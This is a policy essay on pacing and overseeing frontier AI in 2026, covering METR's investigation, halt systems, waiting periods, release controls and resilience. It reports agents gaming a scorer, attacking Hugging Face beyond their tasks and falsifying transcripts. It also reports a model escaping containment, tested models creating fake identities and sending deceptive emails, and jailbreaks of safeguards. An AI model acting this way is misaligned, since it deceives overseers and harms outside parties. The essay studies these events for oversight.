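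On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including an internal one, and were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and some began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had set up without permission, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day.

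METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, others passed parts of the work on, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. This coordination let them reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

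Safety advocates commonly call for more testing. This attack began in a test, which suggests that tests of dangerous skills need containment as strict as any other use of the model. The incident also weakens the common assumption that people can trust the record of what an agent did. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised some of its commands. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but companies that rely on transcripts now have a reason to keep records that their agents cannot alter.

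OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did share more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and it twice invited the team back after the team pointed out gaps in the data.

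METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations could take weeks or months. One of the July investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

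### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

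A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet from an environment that should have had none. *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that monitoring systems detected this and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company's kill switch also failed.

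In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new, separate arrangements for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central halt system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including during training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the models also stop if the system fails.

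Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor triggers the switch. In July the agents used their message board for about three days before they attacked Hugging Face, so a fast switch would have helped only if somebody had understood what they were doing. Noticing such behavior is now harder than stopping it, especially when agents try to falsify their transcripts, as these did.

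OpenAI itself decided when each pause began and ended, but it has since argued for a firmer rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI because new abilities appear at each level.

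### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to cover this stage as well. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause premature, but the spread of AI-assisted AI research across the industry, including at Anthropic, and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that companies now needed to slow down.

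In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would also test the models. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee, would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described. A speed limit would keep companies from handing AI research over to AI entirely. The fifth principle, pacing, would slow frontier development when safety falls behind. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

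Under this plan the government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it commercially. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that a process can remove disputes over these decisions, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. Lifland still supports giving the government this power, as a better option than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

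Amodei and Lifland's group disagree more sharply about the purpose of slowing down. Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland's group expects that reaching very low risk will take many years of slower development, more than the American lead over China allows. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei's principles are a serious programme if a year or two of extra safety work is enough, but at most a first step if a decade is needed.

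### How long should a new model wait?

AI companies have used models for years to do routine jobs such as filtering data and speeding up calculations on their chips. Amodei thinks no company should allow a model to build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. To separate these two cases, he proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

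Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the proposed legal wait, and no agency enforces it. As worded, both versions let staff use the new model for safety research from the first day. The legal version leaves open what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that none was large enough to trigger the wait.

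Such a rule causes only a modest delay because research continues with the previous model. If a company finishes a better model every four months, a 60-day wait means its researchers use the older model for about half of each cycle and lose only the difference between the two. Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

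| Wait before AI research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would give. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are medians from wide ranges, but they suggest that a wait of this length falls far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. This is despite the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer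 inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, and six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects including alignment, which aims to make models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. It also wants to better protect its model weights. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

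Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, assuming that Anthropic delays the pretraining run but continues its other research and development. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Six weeks can therefore greatly affect Anthropic's position among its rivals while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. But the estimate doesn't count what the company might learn in that time. If 100 engineers find a serious flaw in its security or alignment methods, that will be worth far more than the delay itself.

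### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project had published its own proposals in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four tentative options, each more precise but harder to run than the last. They believe the US government could impose some form of pacing immediately, with almost no preparation.

The simplest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

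A second option sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for "transparent" safety research. A company with 100,000 identical chips would then have to allot at least 70,000 to customers and 25,000 to safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for other uses. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the rule would instead require the company to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. The company could still do capability research with that share, but its competitors would get the results.

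| Use | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for outside customers | at least 70% | 70,000 |
| Published safety research | at least 25% | 25,000 |
| Everything else, including private capability research | at most 5% | 5,000 |

If the chips were H200s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, all 100,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The 5,000 available for private research would need about nineteen months, even if the company used them for nothing else. But the limit is a share of the company's chips, so doubling its stock would give it 10,000 for private research. Better algorithms would also let it achieve more with the same 5,000. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure what frontier models can do, partly with private tests that companies cannot prepare for, and to adjust the shares if capabilities rise too fast.

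Another option is for a company to wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This is the same idea as Amodei's waiting period, but long enough that a company finishing a better model every four months would have to do its research with one that was two or three generations old. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either this rule or the compute shares, but not both.

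The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a ceiling, such as a 1 per cent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. That example is not cautious, since a company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11 per cent. The system is attractive because companies could choose how to comply. They might agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing power, or move ahead when they could make a strong case that it was safe. In August the group considered this the best system in principle, if governments could run it well. But the estimates would be subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials. By December, Lifland was arguing that using safety cases to set the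 pace of development was the wrong approach for now, and that limits on computing power for AI research were more promising.

### What outsiders could check

A government could require any of these measures by law, but it would then have to find out whether companies complied. The measures differ a good deal in what an outsider could observe and in how a company could avoid them.

| Measure | What an outsider could see | How a company could avoid it | What depends on its honesty |
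|---|---|---|---|
| Halt system | The results of drills, if the company shares them | Ignore an alarm or restart too soon | Nearly everything |
| Risk assessment | The finished document | Leave out awkward evidence | The choice of evidence |
| Outside testing | How one version of a model performs | Submit a weaker version than staff use | Which model the testers receive |
| Waiting period (14 days to nine months) | Records of when training ended and who used the model | Describe capability research as safety work | The purpose of each use |
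| Delay to one training run | Whether a very large run has started | Use the chips for other research | What happens during the delay |
| Temporary pause | Whether all chips serve outside customers | Sell computing power to a friendly research firm | Who the customers are |
| Compute shares | How many chips each activity uses, and the published research | Hide private research in the customer share | The labels on computing jobs |
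| Risk ceiling | The assessors' estimate | Choose lenient assessors | The evidence behind the estimate |

Even a full pause on training would be hard to verify from outside the building, although rules based on computing power look easiest to check because an auditor can count chips. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, so chips training a model can look much like chips answering customers. An auditor would also need the company's job records and customer accounts. A waiting period before staff use a new model for research would be even harder to verify, since one engineer can ask it a research question in seconds. The auditor would have to search the usage logs and judge what each request was for.

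Embedded evaluators could make most of the other measures easier to verify. They can compare a risk report with the test results behind it, or ask an engineer which model the team used last week. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that Anthropic promised this access in September, and the company has since begun working with evaluators. The White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. Amodei's reason for granting access was that, although Anthropic's risk reports are hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

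Permanent access would give evaluators much more time than METR had at OpenAI, where the first visit was to last only two days. Access alone would not make them independent. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work, worth about $400,000 by its estimate. It also admits that, while negotiating the wording and redactions, it was aware that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations, but would still need the company's engineers to explain what the records mean.

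## How much does control over release achieve?

While a model stays inside a company, the company holds every copy of its weights. Release lets other people use the model but does not necessarily give them a copy. If the model later turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the options left to a developer or government depend mostly on who has the weights.

### What a developer can take back

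In a limited release, the developer runs the model on machines it controls and lets a few chosen organisations use it. General access through a website or programming interface works the same way, except that almost anyone can sign up. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. People often call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires publishing more than the weights.

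| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can withdraw | What it cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | Chosen organisations | All access, for one partner or for everyone | Answers the partners already have |
| General access through an interface | Almost any customer | All access, at the expense of legitimate users | Answers, including any attack code, and data that rivals collected to train their own models |
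| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Its own download page | Every copy already made |

Anthropic showed in June 2026 how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US government order to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. It cut off all users and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that applied to everyone at once.

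A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. Anyone who downloads them can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer, who cannot see who is using it or switch it off. An improved version replaces the old one only if the user wants it to. A court could order websites to remove the file, but that would not affect copies on private disks. So a limited release is reversible only if the partners use the model without receiving its weights, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked.

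Many safeguards are not part of the weights either. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is safer for general use partly because smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, a skilled user could have run the model without the classifiers and retrained it to stop refusing. The result might have been close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners.

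A developer can keep reviewing a hosted model after release, because it can still withdraw the model if the results are bad. With open weights, the developer has to finish the review before publication and allow for what users may do later, such as training the model further, giving it better tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. A developer could offer a model through an interface for several months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. That would provide evidence from real use, though only with the safeguards on.

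### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The US government's interest in release grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. The Trump administration, which had generally opposed AI regulation, drafted an executive order that gave the government up to 90 days to review new models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the review as voluntary, while The Next Web calls it mandatory.

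Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The change reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

On 2 June he signed a narrower text, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They may also work with the government to choose those partners, who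 get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The order's framework sets a maximum of 30 days before release, so a developer that offered two days would still be within it. News reports often shortened this to a 30-day review before release, which makes it sound stricter than it is. The order gives officials no power to reject a model or demand changes, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

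Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and the next day the administration discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. It did not publish the text, which was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

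Outsiders know about Washington's AI rulebook mostly through unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rulebook covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that neither term is clearly defined. Under the rulebook, companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. This would be a rare government limit on internal deployment, but it would come late, since staff may already have used earlier versions for months.

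### What officials did about named models

Within ten days of signing the order, the administration went well beyond it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department responded with the export controls of 12 June. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations (roughly 100, according to Quartz, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

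Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, thirteen days after the partners.

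In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House would go further and approve which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, it would do so through Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and a White House official told it that the government does not approve releases. The events of June support part of CNBC's account, because officials decided who could use Mythos 5 and influenced who got GPT-5.6. Those events do not show that every later list of partners needed approval. Google, for example, said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which is what the order asks for.

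### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, called these practices a "de facto licensing system" in August (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). He concedes that no single step creates such a system, but argues that officials now set the standard, influence who gets early access and affect when the public can use a model. He also sees the action against Anthropic as a threat to every other developer. Critics of regulation have reached a similar conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had really set up involuntary preapproval, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also speaks of de facto licensing.

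The White House denies that it approves releases. After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, an official replied in the site's *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less careful, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

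The order and the export controls can legally coexist. The official told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing, but its text states only that this section does not authorise it. The government cited separate national security powers for the controls on Anthropic. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system without a basis in statute. That may be right, but a company losing sales every day has a strong reason to settle before a court can rule. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated, and the controls ended after 18 days.

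The OpenAI case is harder to interpret. Conner infers that the company agreed to a limited launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this approach was "not our preferred long term model", so the company would probably have launched more widely if officials had not asked it to limit the release.

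| Usual feature of a licensing system | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The developer must apply before release | No, submission is voluntary |
| Officials can stop a release | In practice yes, through export controls or pressure |
| The criteria are public | No |
| Officials must decide by a deadline | The order limits early access to 30 days, but the export controls had no announced end date |
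| The developer gets reasons | Anthropic's letter gave no details of the security concern |

The phrase "de facto licensing" fits the government's power to keep an American company's hosted model off the market, but it describes safety oversight less well. A developer can decline to submit a model, and officials may then learn of a danger only after launch. Developers also have no published standard to meet. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

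### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

A limited release can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that organisations responsible for important software could use Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic then added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as energy, water and healthcare (The Decoder, *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*). Many maintain code that others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

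OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives vetted defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and lets security firms build OpenAI's models into their products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten in the software behind Safari. Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate attacks on popular software. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. The timing suggests that the fix broke several working attacks, though the contestants may have had other reasons to withdraw.

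Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the Glasswing flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that checking and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. Keeping unpatched flaws secret makes sense, because publishing them would help attackers. But Anthropic could still publish how many flaws each group of partners had confirmed and fixed, which would let outsiders judge whether the programme was making software safer.

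The head start may also be short. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already widely available, scored 81.8 per cent, so by this measure OpenAI was holding back little extra skill. In July, three months after Glasswing began, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark does not show that Kimi K3 is as good at hacking, but Glasswing's partners cannot assume they have years to finish their repairs.

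### What a test before release can show

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Three days after launch, the government was acting on the narrower bypass that Amazon had found. Testers' failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that there are none.

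They can also disagree about how much a weakness matters. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

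Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon bypass would probably score low on added ability. Such a scale would have given officials and the company something specific to argue about, though it would not have settled whether to withdraw Fable 5.

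The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review period might be too short to identify the risks. More time would help only if the tests were realistic. In July the UK institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with real internet access and some safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, which Anthropic's partners were already using, took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, and the researchers do not fully understand why. Testing on a sealed network would have protected the people affected but could not have revealed this behaviour towards them.

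A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report found early in 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. This is less of a problem when a model does well on a test of skill, since a model that breaks into a difficult system has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the setting. But a poor result could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it held back, and good behaviour during a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later.

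The federal benchmark also measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that secretly pursued its own goals, might fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. The unpublished framework's reference to national security risk may be broader, but outsiders cannot tell. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on money from AI developers.

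Even a perfect test just before release would not affect earlier stages of development. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restrictions on release do not slow frontier development. During the nineteen days when the public could not use Fable 5, the order still allowed Anthropic to train its successor.

### Objections from smaller and open-weight developers

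Smaller developers complain that their largest competitors have seen rules they have not. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its publication.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks the United States fears most. These risks do not justify hiding who may submit a model, how long a review takes or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute, NIST, to publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing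 rules of this kind would answer much of the complaint and make favouritism easier to spot.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Their developers avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. From a safety standpoint, open-weight models need scrutiny more than closed ones do, because nobody can withdraw them after release, while a company can withdraw a closed model within hours.

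Sacks and others reply that American restrictions mainly help China. According to The Next Web, Sacks wrote after the launch of Kimi K3 that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. A voluntary American review cannot bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, all of which publish weights. Limited release also concentrates power. In early June Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the EU lost it days later because of an American order. A government that could download a comparable model would not depend on decisions made in Washington or San Francisco.

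These arguments are strong for models that resemble ones already available. If people can download Kimi K2.7, an American open-weight model with similar abilities adds little danger, and a review could clear it quickly. The arguments are much weaker for a model well ahead of every open rival, because publishing it would give attackers something new and let competitors abroad start from the same point. Few small developers have such a model, so a rule that compared each open-weight release with what people can already download would not restrict most of them.

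## How much risk can be managed once a model is in use?

Once people are using a model, a developer that hosts it can watch for abuse, and everyone else can make abuse harder to carry out. Some researchers think most public effort should focus on how people use AI and how well hospitals, banks and power grids can withstand an attack. They would leave development largely alone, apart from transparency requirements.

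### The case for governing use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this position most fully in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed whole economies but stayed under human control. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because a better model changes little until firms build products around it and reorganise their work. Electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software firm Epic made a sepsis detection tool that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

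Slow adoption gives regulators time to learn, and many of them already know their sectors. After the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, financial regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause a falling market. They didn't need to regulate the design of trading algorithms in general. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this approach has worked badly for social media, where researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms cause. Sector rules therefore work best when investigators can trace an accident to a product, as they usually can with a car or an aircraft.

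Because they think harm depends on context, they also doubt a model's own safeguards against misuse. An attacker can divide a phishing campaign into innocent steps, such as reading public profiles and drafting a polite message. Only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan, so the model cannot detect it. Controls on the model strict enough to stop the attacker would also block legitimate work.

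Narayanan and Kapoor also think that licences for developers or bans on open weights would leave the market to a few firms. Thousands of products might then depend on the same model, and one flaw in it could expose them all, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the most capable models.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic argument but not the conclusion about safety. He asked whether AI is normal at all, and worried that it may acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, which could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered the same month in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They pointed out that their case on misuse had never depended on slow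 adoption, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. Their case depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

They want strong justification for any measure that acts before harm occurs, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June did all three. Officials acted on a demonstration rather than an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the executive branch decided alone.

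### How the tools reduce harm

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides the measures available after a capability spreads into avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm, and remedying what follows. Account monitoring belongs to the first group. A developer that hosts its model can scan conversations for signs of an attack and have staff review suspicious accounts. A single request to find a flaw in a router looks like ordinary security work, but an account's history can show that the user is looking for such flaws at a thousand hospitals, which would be suspicious.

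The developer can then withdraw access, which interrupts the attack if the attacker has no other model. A patient attacker may spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models, so developers need to warn one another. Users also lose some privacy to monitoring, which doesn't cover anyone running downloaded weights. Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally favour open models, acknowledge that closed ones may be easier to monitor.

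Sector rules limit what a system can do even if the model behaves badly. A bank can require a person to approve large transfers, and a hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients before relying on it. Bank supervisors can also check a bank's defences without knowing which model an attacker might use. In *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, Bracken (2026) reports that after a breach of a Treasury system, the heads of four US financial regulators told House members on 1 December that they were "vigilant" about cyber threats.

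Biological attacks offer more places to intervene, because a plan for a pathogen is useless without materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. Screening works whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, but it works poorly if one supplier doesn't do it or if the design is too new to resemble any known pathogen or toxin. Kapoor and Narayanan would also use AI tools to judge whether new compounds are dangerous, and ask trusted experts to try to defeat the checks.

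Investigating incidents mostly serves to prevent later attacks. If investigators learn that a criminal group used a model to choose its victims, developers can look for the same pattern in other accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 that researchers knew very little about how attackers use AI, partly because the AI Incident Database relies on news reports. They favour mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.

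Repairing software takes away the attacker's opportunity. Once a hospital has fixed a flaw, no model can exploit it there, including a stolen one.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The executive order that created the voluntary review of new models also required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its members as the Treasury and defence secretaries, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

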